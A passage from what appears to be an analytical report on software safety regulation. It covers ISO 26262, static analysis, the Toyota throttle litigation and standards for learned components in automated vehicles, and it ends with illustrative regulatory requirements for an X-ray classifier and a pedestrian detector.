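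ISO highly recommends low complexity at every ASIL, and NVIDIA also departs from this recommendation for some functions. It limits most functions to 10 independent paths, by a standard measure, but exempts those that a tool has proved free of run-time errors, reasoning that the proof reduces the risk complexity would otherwise create. For those functions, NVIDIA has in effect replaced a rule about how code should look with stronger evidence about what the code does. A developer of a learned component would have to argue similarly, since many of the listed methods make little sense for weights.

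### How far developers must trust their tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets out how much evidence a developer needs that a tool works. The developer first assesses whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the software or fail to detect one, then estimates how likely other measures are to prevent or reveal the malfunction. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

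| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | High confidence that someone would notice | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A static analyser can always miss an error, so the second row applies. If thorough tests would almost certainly catch whatever the analyser misses, the analyser is TCL1 and needs no qualification. If the developer skips some of those tests because the analyser reported no overflows, it may become TCL3 and need more evidence, because the developer now relies on it more.

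To qualify a TCL3 tool for ASIL D software, ISO highly recommends either validating the tool, typically by running it on a large set of test programs, or using a tool whose maker followed a safety standard. It highly recommends relying on a record of successful past use only for ASIL A and B.

Validation also has to cover how the developer has set up the tool. Black Duck sells a kit that checks whether Coverity is correctly configured in a customer's own build system and reports the results. The kit could catch some of the silent failures that Tang and colleagues found, in which an analyser reported success without parsing all of the code.

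Ansys states that its proof tool, Design Verifier, is not qualified, although its code generator is. Developers can still use Design Verifier to look for overflows or divisions by zero, but they would have to address its qualification before using its proofs to justify less testing. A tool that verifies neural networks would probably be TCL3 if a carmaker relied on its proofs, because tests could check only a tiny share of the inputs each proof covers. The wrong answers in the 2026 verification competition suggest that many such tools would have trouble qualifying.

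### How a voluntary standard gains force

Contracts are the most direct way to make static analysis binding, which ISO 26262 only recommends and no law mentions. Carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers, and under ISO 26262 a carmaker and its supplier sign a development interface agreement that divides the safety work between them. Black Duck reports that its customers typically use these agreements to specify analysis tools, the scope of MISRA checks and the reports that suppliers must deliver. Suppliers then pass the requirements on to their own suppliers, so static analysis is also binding for companies at the end of the chain.

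Approval rules can also give manufacturers a reason to follow ISO 26262. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, requires the manufacturer to explain the outline of the software and identify the design methods and tools it used. The regulation does not name the methods, but a manufacturer that followed ISO 26262 can list the ones it used to meet that standard. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mainly investigates afterwards.

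A manufacturer may also have to defend its methods in court after an accident, where a lawyer can ask why an engineer ignored a method that the rest of the industry recommends. This pressure may grow in Europe under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an analyser's old warnings.

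### The Toyota case

The best-known test of static analysis in a car began with reports that Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, in which software reads the pedal's position and controls how much air reaches the engine. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to investigate.

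NASA's engineers published their results in February 2011. They had analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, concentrating on the 2005 Camry. They used three static analysers, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, along with SPIN, a tool that explores the possible orders of events in a model of the software. The analysers produced thousands of warnings. More than 2,000 of CodeSonar's warnings concerned global variables (variables that any part of a program can change) declared with different types in different files. The engineers found no software fault that would explain the drivers' reports, but they cautioned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

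A second team studied Toyota's code for more than a year and reached a different conclusion. One of its members, the software engineer Michael Barr, testified for the plaintiffs in the lawsuit over a September 2007 crash in Oklahoma. The crash, in a 2005 Camry, injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. *Toyota's killer firmware* (2013), published in the electronics magazine EDN, summarises Barr's testimony. He reported about 80,000 violations of MISRA C and about 11,000 global variables, and he considered 67 functions too complex to test.

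Barr's theory of the crash depended on an overflow of the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data. Toyota had said that its software used at most 41 percent of the stack, but Barr calculated 94 percent, without counting some recursive functions that could use more. An overflow could overwrite the data that the operating system used to keep its tasks running. Tests on a car showed that if one particular task stopped, the throttle could stay open, and the driver might then have to take their foot completely off the brake before a safety mechanism would act. Barr also testified that the car's memory lacked the error-correcting hardware that NASA had believed it had.

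In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages.

Whether software caused the crash remains disputed. Barr's team showed that the throttle could stick open if the task stopped, but the testers had stopped the task deliberately. Nobody demonstrated that the task had stopped in Bookout's car, though such a failure might leave no trace. NHTSA considered trapped and sticking pedals the only known defects behind the reports, and attributed most other cases to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. A civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not. Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement with US prosecutors in 2014 concerned misleading statements about floor mats and pedals, so it did not resolve whether software was at fault.

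The MISRA count was probably the weakest part of Barr's technical case. In the studies by Boogerd and Moonen, most MISRA rules did not predict faults, so even 80,000 violations would be weak evidence that this software could hold a throttle open. They might be better evidence of how carefully the company worked, which is relevant to a jury deciding whether it was negligent.

The stack calculation is better evidence. Finding recursion and adding up the memory each function needs are both static analysis, and they address a specific way the software can fail. ONR discourages recursion in protection software, and ISO now highly recommends avoiding it at ASIL C and D. But to link a stack overflow to an open throttle, Barr needed tests on a real car and knowledge of how the operating system and the memory worked. NASA's engineers had excellent tools and similar code, but their analysis, like the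 proof about the pump's flow rate, depended on its assumptions, and their information about the hardware was wrong.

ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in late 2011, so Toyota could not have followed it when it designed the car. If the standard had existed, Toyota could have run a static analyser, as the standard highly recommends, and received thousands of warnings much like NASA's. It is hard to say whether the company would have noticed the ones that mattered.

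### How much of ISO 26262 fits a learned component

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined whether the methods in Part 6 could work for machine learning. They used the 2011 edition, in which they counted 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units. They assumed that developers would use learning only inside units and would write the code that connects the units.

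They sorted the 34 techniques into three groups. Some apply without change, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. For example, a tester can try extreme inputs on a network just as on a program. Others need adapting. In a walk-through, engineers go through a program together to look for mistakes, which they can't do directly with millions of weights. About 40 percent of the techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, do not apply at all, such as the rule against using the same variable name twice.

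A higher proportion of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but most of those were for the lower ASILs, so the standard offered the least help with the highest-risk functions.

In a 2018 follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki went through the requirements one by one, this time counting 83 methods. The table summarises their conclusions about the methods for verifying a unit's design and code.

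| Method in the 2011 edition | Use for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Walk-through and inspection | possible only if people can interpret the model |
| Semi-formal verification | search for inputs that produce a wrong output |
| Formal verification | prove that the model meets a partial specification |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | specific to code, though some models have a similar structure that a tool could extract |
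| Static code analysis | check stated properties of the model, or have it explain its answers |
| Semantic code analysis | translate the model into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse |

Salay and Czarnecki thought static analysis had some use for learned components, and cited Reluplex as an example. They found rules about how to write code the hardest to transfer. The coding guidelines generally did not apply, and neither did the ten design principles, which include limits on pointers and recursion. The three measures of code coverage would need replacements. They suggested neuron coverage, but later studies found that it is often a poor indicator of how many faults a set of tests can reveal.

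The follow-up also estimates how much of the standard would still work under two conditions. It gives highly recommended methods a weight of 2 and recommended methods a weight of 1. The score for each ASIL is the total weight of the methods that still work, divided by the total weight of all the methods. For example, if a table had two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one highly recommended method still worked, the score would be 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.4. The results below are averages over the four ASILs.

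| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor weights that people can interpret. The follow-up gives no score for that combination, but the score could be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing, the lower figure in each column.

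The figure of 0.26 now looks too pessimistic. Salay and Czarnecki assumed that people need to understand a component to interpret the results of formal verification or static analysis, but engineers can use a proof or a counterexample about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks without understanding the weights. The figure for testing without a specification probably needs less revision, since perception networks still lack one.

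Another difficulty is how to treat a failed test. Under ISO 26262, every failure on a known test case is serious at every ASIL, because a programmer can always correct the code for that case. But a network almost always fails some tests, and retraining it to fix one failure can cause others. ONR's rules raise the same problem. The follow-up notes that engineers accept a very low rate of unavoidable random failures in hardware, and that a standard might treat learned components in a similar way. However, unlike a hardware part, which usually fails at random, a network may fail every time it sees a person in a particular kind of coat.

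To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki proposed 12 new requirements. Some seem practical, such as requiring developers to show that they need machine learning at all, check their data against written requirements, and choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job. Two others are much harder to meet. Developers would have to show that every feature the model uses has a causal connection to the correct answer, and examine why each test passed or failed. Both tasks depend on explanation methods that often fail basic checks.

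Salay and colleagues also suggested that ISO state the purpose of a technique instead of its details. The rule on variable names, for example, is meant to help people understand the software and notice mistakes, so ISO could require some accepted way of making the software clearer. This would make the standard more flexible, as NVIDIA's exemption for proved code already does. But a vague purpose is easier to satisfy on paper, and there may be no accepted way to achieve it for a neural network.

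Salay and colleagues' advice against end-to-end learning has had less influence. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, leaving no separate units to verify, which they thought incompatible with ISO 26262. Several companies, including Tesla and Wayve, have since built driving systems around such networks.

### Standards for learned driving functions

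ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO states that the standard does not address the "nominal performance" of a system. It applies if a pedestrian detector misses someone because a memory chip failed, but there may be no malfunction in the standard's sense if the hardware and code work as designed and the network does not recognise the person.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers this second kind of hazard, which it calls insufficiency of the intended functionality. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or harmless. They try to make known hazards acceptably rare and to discover unknown ones, for example through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. The standard lists possible methods and leaves developers to justify their choice. Salay and Czarnecki, who reviewed a draft, noted that it concentrated on testing the vehicle and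 did not set requirements for developing the software.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with AI in vehicles. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and has to review within a few years. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the life of an AI component, from safety requirements and training data through testing to monitoring on the road, and the developer has to assemble the results into an argument that the component is safe. It mainly sets out a process and allows a choice of methods. It has no simple equivalent of ISO 26262's row on static code analysis, which has a grade for each ASIL.

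ISO 26262 is changing slowly. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in November 2024 and is developing a revision. It has also marked Part 3, which covers hazard analysis, for revision. Salay and colleagues wanted that part's definition of a hazard to include cases where a driver trusts the automation too much and stops paying attention, even though nothing has malfunctioned. For now the method tables remain as they were in 2018, and a carmaker has to combine three ISO documents to cover a pedestrian detector.

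### Approval rules for automated driving

Regulators who approve automated vehicles set more outcomes, and some of those in UN Regulation No. 157 are precise enough to test on a track. The original version, which allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crossed in full view at up to 5 kilometres per hour.

For another vehicle that cuts in ahead at a lower speed, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than

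*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula comes from simple mechanics. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs *v*² / 12 metres to lose its extra speed, and at the original difference in speed it would cover that distance in *v* / 12 seconds. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before full braking. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, so the car has to avoid any vehicle that cuts in more than about 12 metres ahead. The rule also requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

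Engineers can check these requirements for any kind of software by observing whether the car hits the dummy in a track test, but a few such tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

The authority therefore examines documents too. For the hazard analysis, the UN regulation lists three methods and also allows any similar process. One of the three is fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of possible causes. The manufacturer can keep confidential analyses on its own premises as long as the authority may inspect them. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021, and in late 2024 approved a version for speeds up to 95 kilometres per hour. So an authority can approve an automated driving system based on documents, an audit and driving tests, without any rule on how the manufacturer must analyse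 a network's weights.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a much broader regulation, a set of common rules for fully automated driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the rules jointly. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Because the text is a global technical regulation, how it binds a carmaker depends on the national law that implements it.

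The overall requirement is an outcome, that the system pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this with structured evidence, which is essentially a safety case. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists the other main requirements:

- audited safety management over the whole life of the system
- credible testing
- monitoring and reporting of how the system performs on the road
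- a device in the car that records data about automated driving.

*Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on the Chinese government's news site, says the regulation also prescribes methods for testing and assessment. The regulation therefore requires both an outcome and some named forms of evidence. This evidence concerns the company's management and the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Neither report mentions an analysis of source code or weights.

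China plans more specific rules. Its mandatory standard, which was awaiting approval in June 2026, includes standardised test scenarios, according to the same report. Xinhua adds that China will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and for Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their permitted conditions. Standard scenarios make it easier to compare products and harder for a manufacturer to choose only the tests its car passes. They also give every manufacturer a reason to train its network on those scenarios, so a good result may be weaker evidence of how the car handles other situations.

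Britain has set the broadest safety outcome. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles with the aim that automated vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Draft principles followed in June 2026. The Act's test names no method of analysis and applies to any technology, so it will not become outdated when carmakers redesign their networks.

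It is also very hard to measure before a vehicle is on the road. About five people die for every billion miles that vehicles travel in Britain. By the same calculation as for failure-free tests, a manufacturer would need about 920 million miles without a death to show with 99 percent confidence that its cars do better than that. The average includes drunk and reckless drivers, so showing that the cars match a careful and competent driver would take even more miles. A major change to the software could make much of that evidence obsolete, and carmakers now send such changes to cars several times a year.

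## Whether a rule should name a method or set an outcome

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether rules should name methods or set outcomes. Penny, Eaton and colleagues compare two rules for the owner of a cliff in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. The outcome rule requires the owner to stop people falling over the edge, and the method rule requires a rail one metre high. An inspector can measure the rail, but a child may climb over it. The outcome rule covers the child too, but the owner of a new cliff path can't prove in advance that nobody will fall.

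*Goal-Based Safety Standards* (Rae and McDermid, 2012) attributes people's preferences for naming a method or setting an outcome to different assumptions about regulation. It reaches no definitive conclusion on whether the evidence favours either approach.

### The case for naming a method

A regulator can check whether a developer used a named method without having to judge a whole safety argument. Some people therefore claim that outcome rules need more competent regulators. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, proposed studies to test this claim. The claim seems plausible, because a bad safety argument can look thorough. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* cites an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

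However, a named method is easy to check only if the rule describes it precisely. An FDA reviewer can see whether a pump submission includes a static analysis report, but the pump guidance gives no standard for judging the report.

A common rule also stops companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety work. If one pump manufacturer pays for static analysis and another does not, the second can charge less, and hospitals probably won't notice the difference. Littlewood and colleagues saw a related problem in the nuclear industry, where operators adopted cheap safety measures with little debate but were tempted to argue against expensive ones. Tuohey, in *Lessons From Practices and Standards in Safety-Critical and Regulated Sectors*, adds that complying with a standard can lead a company to make improvements it would otherwise struggle to motivate.

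The same rule can still cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. It may also do little for the best developers. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports on a 2014 workshop about software safety standards, where several participants thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without any standard. If they were right, the benefit of a standard comes mainly from improving weaker developers or keeping them out of the market.

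A rule that names a method can also help a buyer obtain a supplier's code, because the buyer can say that the regulator expects someone to analyse it. This works only if the supplier wants the business enough to agree. Littlewood and colleagues warned in 1998 that the nuclear industry was losing its power to demand custom designs, and urged national regulators to agree on what they expected, to give suppliers one clear target. A large carmaker could probably get the weights of a pedestrian detector from its supplier. A single hospital has much less power over the maker of an X-ray classifier, so a regulator might have to require the manufacturer to give the weights to an independent laboratory.

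The last argument is that a requirement creates a market for better tools. Littlewood and colleagues reported a shortage of tools for safety-critical software, and companies now sell analysers specifically for ISO 26262. But tools for verifying neural networks have improved greatly though no rule requires them. A rule can also encourage the wrong improvements. If regulators count MISRA violations, toolmakers have a reason to detect more of them, whether or not those violations predict faults.

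### The case for leaving the method open

Nobody has shown convincingly that software safety standards reduce failures. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any of them improved products cost-effectively. They were more worried that the standards were generally written so that nobody could find out. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly concluded that there was "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". Graydon and Holloway still found little compelling evidence several years later.

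One reason is that good safety-critical software has very few faults or failures to count. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that such software should be good enough that nobody expects to find faults in the final checks or see failures in use. Aviation has strict software standards and an excellent safety record, but Graydon and Holloway note that careful developers could have produced both.

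McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, proposes judging standards by how much uncertainty they remove. A standard's higher levels of rigour should remove more uncertainty than its lower ones. He speculates that some standards, such as the European railway software standard EN 50128, would fail this test. ISO 26262 gives static code analysis the same grade at every ASIL, unlike some other methods, so that grade would not help ISO 26262 pass.

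The lack of evidence is a weaker argument against naming static analysis than it may seem. The National Research Council recommended static analysis to developers and thought they should have to justify departures from best practice. It objected to treating a good process as sufficient evidence of a good product. Advocates of outcome rules also lack strong evidence that those rules work better.

Rules that name methods can encourage companies to do the required work without learning much from it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the standards of their time were too weak for compliance to show that a system was fit for its purpose. The National Research Council found that some certification schemes were largely ineffective and others counterproductive. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter that discusses the general safety standard IEC 61508, suggests requiring developers to assess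 properties of the software that directly establish its fitness. A rule could do this and still name a method, for example by requiring a sound analysis showing that the dose calculation never overflows. That requirement is harder to satisfy with an empty report than one that only asks for "static analysis". But outcome rules can also produce useless paperwork, as the Nimrod case shows.

A rule that names a method can also become outdated. Graydon and Holloway cite a ban on most backward jumps in assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The ban might have prevented errors when programmers wrote in assembly, but it does not apply to most modern languages. Software standards also tend to assume that a developer writes new code by hand. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly say in *Software Safety Arguments* that the standards deal poorly with bought-in software and with programs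 that generate code.

Revising a standard can take many years. In *Collected stopgap measures*, a 2018 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a member of a German standards committee describes presenting proposals on IEC 61508 in January 2010. Most members of a related committee then opposed using formal methods for critical software. The committee agreed on the wording of a proposal in October 2016, and an international project team was at work by 2018. By comparison, strong evidence against neuron coverage appeared in 2020, three years after it was proposed.

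Rule-makers can reduce this delay by putting methods in a separate document. ONR does this with its inspectors' guide. The aviation standards body EUROCAE published a *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012), which lists the changes and additions to the main software standard's objectives for developers who use formal methods.

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried both approaches and had problems with each. In 1991 it issued Def Stan 00-55 as an interim standard for safety-critical software. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) says the standard became an important forum for the British debate over formal methods. Fenton and Neil describe it as highly contentious because it mandated those methods. The ministry declared it obsolete in 2005, expecting a more general standard to give developers the guidance they needed. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014)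 reports that this guidance "proved elusive". People kept downloading the old standard, and the ministry decided to issue a new version because it needed clarity and consistency when buying software.

A named method may also block a better one. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed rules suit AI badly because the technology varies widely and changes quickly. A regulator who writes such a rule has to know the right action in advance. Their example is a ban on using race as a model input. The model may still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may prevent developers from detecting this.

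Most safety standards address this objection by letting developers use alternatives. Graydon and Holloway note that the aviation software standard explicitly permits other methods if the certifier agrees. But most developers will probably choose the listed method because it needs less justification.

Companies also tend to name methods for themselves when the regulator does not. *Minding the Gap* describes railways that operate under very general safety rules but have detailed manuals of their own. One manual requires a certain proportion of a train's brakes to work and the train to stop within a certain distance. If a rule for AI leaves the method open, each company may therefore choose its own, and the public may never see the choice.

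### Rules about how a company manages risk

Coglianese and Crum favour a third kind of rule, which they call management-based regulation. It requires a company to identify its product's risks, plan how to control them, monitor the results and update the plan. Outsiders may audit the plan. The company chooses most of the methods because it usually knows more about its product than the regulator does.

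There is some evidence from other industries that requiring companies to plan for risks works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan for pollution prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt safety plans. But pollution and food poisoning are common enough to measure, and a rule for reactor software or automated cars would be much harder to evaluate.

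Their main example from driving is the 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road at night. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have called for more night-time testing. That is possible, but a reviewer can also miss an obvious gap, and people may not read a management plan closely.

Coglianese and Crum think regulators can combine specific rules with management-based ones when a problem and its solution are well understood. They also say it would be reasonable to expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same performance test as any other braking system. Their argument for management-based rules is strongest for general-purpose models with many uses, and weaker for a network that only detects collapsed lungs or pedestrians.

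### The conditions that made static analysis nameable

Fenton and Neil suggest that prescriptive rules may work better for mature and well-understood technologies. For an analysis method, this can be broken down into six conditions:

- The rule-maker knows in advance what class of defect the method should find.
- Someone has measured how many of those defects it finds.
- Another person can repeat the analysis and get the same result.
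- The analyst has access to what the method examines.
- There is good reason to trust the tools.
- A developer can use something else if there is a good justification.

Rule-makers met the condition about defects before they named static analysis. Programmers had known about buffer overflows and uninitialised variables for decades, and FDA's pump guidance lists both. Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward would go further and replace the technique tables in IEC 61508 with a scheme based on sets of defects and faults. This would make the reason for each method clearer than a grade in a table does.

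Results were also mostly reproducible, since the same version of a conventional analyser, with the same settings, should normally give the same warnings for the same code. Access to code was only partial, because manufacturers often lacked the code for bought-in parts.

The rules allowed developers to depart from a named method if they justified it. The ISO standard that recommends static analysis also introduced requirements for confidence in tools, and ONR expects tools to be qualified. FDA's pump guidance has no comparable requirement.

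Most of the good measurements of detection rates came after FDA and ISO had named static analysis. FDA had encouraging results from its own laboratory, but the main independent tests on real bugs, which found lower detection rates, appeared years later, in 2018 and 2022. The NXP studies of MISRA rules did appear before ISO 26262, but their results should have made ISO less confident in coding rules.

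It was still defensible for rules to name static analysis without those measurements. Each warning points to a particular line, so an engineer can check whether it is correct. A false alarm wastes some time, but a correct warning can lead the engineer to fix a dangerous fault. Static analysis is therefore useful even if it finds only a small share of faults, provided nobody treats a clean report as proof that the software is safe. A measured detection rate matters much more for methods whose individual findings are hard to check, such as saliency maps.

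### Applying the conditions to AI methods

The table applies the six conditions to the main methods for learned components. The last column suggests what a regulator might accept instead if a developer had good reason not to use the method.

| Method | Known defect class | Measured detection | Reproducible | Access needed | Trusted tools | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness verification | yes: the answer changes within a stated range | complete within that range if the tool is sound and reaches an answer | mostly; rounding and time limits can change results | weights | partly; most tools in the 2026 competition made errors | dense testing within the same range |
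| Statistical testing | no particular class; it measures overall failures | calculable from the number of tests | yes, within sampling error | working system and labelled cases | yes for the arithmetic; labels may be wrong | a clinical trial or supervised use |
| Neuron coverage | no | poor in most studies | yes, if the threshold is fixed | weights or internal values | no accepted pass mark | coverage of input conditions |
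| Explanation methods | sometimes, such as a suspected shortcut | no general figure; several methods fail basic checks | the map often is, but people may interpret it differently | usually weights | no | changing the suspected feature and testing again |
| Subgroup testing | yes: poor results in a named group | calculable from the size of the group | yes, with the same group definitions | working system, labels and group records | yes for the arithmetic; records may be incomplete | monitoring after release, with a warning to users |

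Statistical and subgroup testing rank highest. They also don't require the manufacturer to reveal its model's weights, so independent testing is easier to arrange. FDA's regulations for some AI devices already require results for important groups of patients.

Neuron coverage is not ready to be required by a rule. A regulator who required a saliency map would probably receive many convincing pictures of little value, and would do better to require a test of whether the model relies on the suspected shortcut.

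Robustness verification is harder to judge. In one respect it meets the conditions better than static analysis did in 2010, because a sound tool, when it can reach an answer, finds every violation within the stated range. But that range may have little to do with the danger. Weaver and colleagues recommend judging evidence by its relevance to the safety goal, how much of the goal it covers, and how independent it is of other evidence. A proof for every change of one brightness step covers that property very well, but the property may be almost irrelevant to road safety. A rule should therefore name a range that corresponds to conditions in actual use.

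### Illustration: a medical image classifier

The following requirement applies to a network that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Both the requirement and its numbers are illustrative, and no regulator has proposed it.

1. Method: subgroup testing of the exact version for sale, with its weights fixed.
2. Property: in every group, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval must be at least 80 percent for both sensitivity and specificity.
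3. Data: each group must include 200 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 200 without, from at least five hospitals that supplied no training images. The groups are children, patients without a chest drain, and patients X-rayed on each make of machine that the manufacturer supports.
4. Independent party: a laboratory that the manufacturer does not own chooses the hospitals, keeps the images secret and runs the test.
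5. Reporting: the laboratory sends the regulator all results, including those of earlier versions that failed. The manufacturer publishes the results for each group.
6. Exception: if a group has too few cases, the manufacturer may use fewer, but must explain why and warn buyers that the evidence is limited.
7. Review date: the requirement expires after three years unless the regulator renews it.

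To pass, the network has to find at least 172 of the 200 collapsed lungs in each group. Suppose that among patients without a drain, 170 of the collapses are large and 30 are small. A network that finds every large collapse but only two small ones passes, even though some of the 28 it misses could grow and become dangerous. The regulator could add small collapses as a separate group, but someone would have to think of it first.

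False alarms could also make the device unsafe. A network with 86 percent sensitivity and specificity passes, but if 1 in 100 X-rays at a hospital shows a collapsed lung, the network raises about 16 false alarms for every real case it finds. Doctors might start to ignore it, just as programmers ignore an analyser with too many false alarms. A stricter specificity requirement would help, but the right figure depends on how common the condition is and how the hospital uses the alerts.

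### Illustration: a pedestrian detector

This second requirement is also only an illustration.

1. Method: robustness verification of the weights that the car will use, allowing for rounding in the car's computer.
2. Property: in at least 950 of 1,000 images, the detector must find the marked pedestrian, and the analysis must prove that it still does so after any permitted change.
3. Data and input range: the images come from recordings in at least ten cities, with a third of them made at night. The permitted change is any uniform darkening of up to 40 percent.
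4. Independent party: a testing organisation appointed by the approval authority selects the images at random and repeats the analysis with a different tool.
5. Reporting: the carmaker reports proofs, counterexamples and unsettled images separately, with the tool's version, settings and logs.
6. Exception: if the tool can't settle an image within an hour, the carmaker may run the detector at 1,000 evenly spaced levels of darkening instead. It must list these images, and there may be no more than 200 of them.
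7. Review date: the requirement expires after two years unless the authority renews it.

Uniform darkening should be easier to analyse than separate changes to each pixel, because a single number determines the whole altered image. The exception exists because current tools may not be able to do this analysis for a full-size commercial detector.

A carmaker could meet this requirement with a detector that never recognises people pushing bicycles. If ten of the 1,000 images show such a person, the detector can miss all ten and up to 40 other pedestrians and still pass. The proofs would be correct but wouldn't cover the people the detector missed.

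A better detector would not necessarily make the car safe either. According to Coglianese and Crum, the system in the Arizona crash detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, or whether their paths would cross. A detector could meet this whole requirement and still send its results to software that makes the same mistake. To catch that, the authority would also need to test whether the whole car stops.
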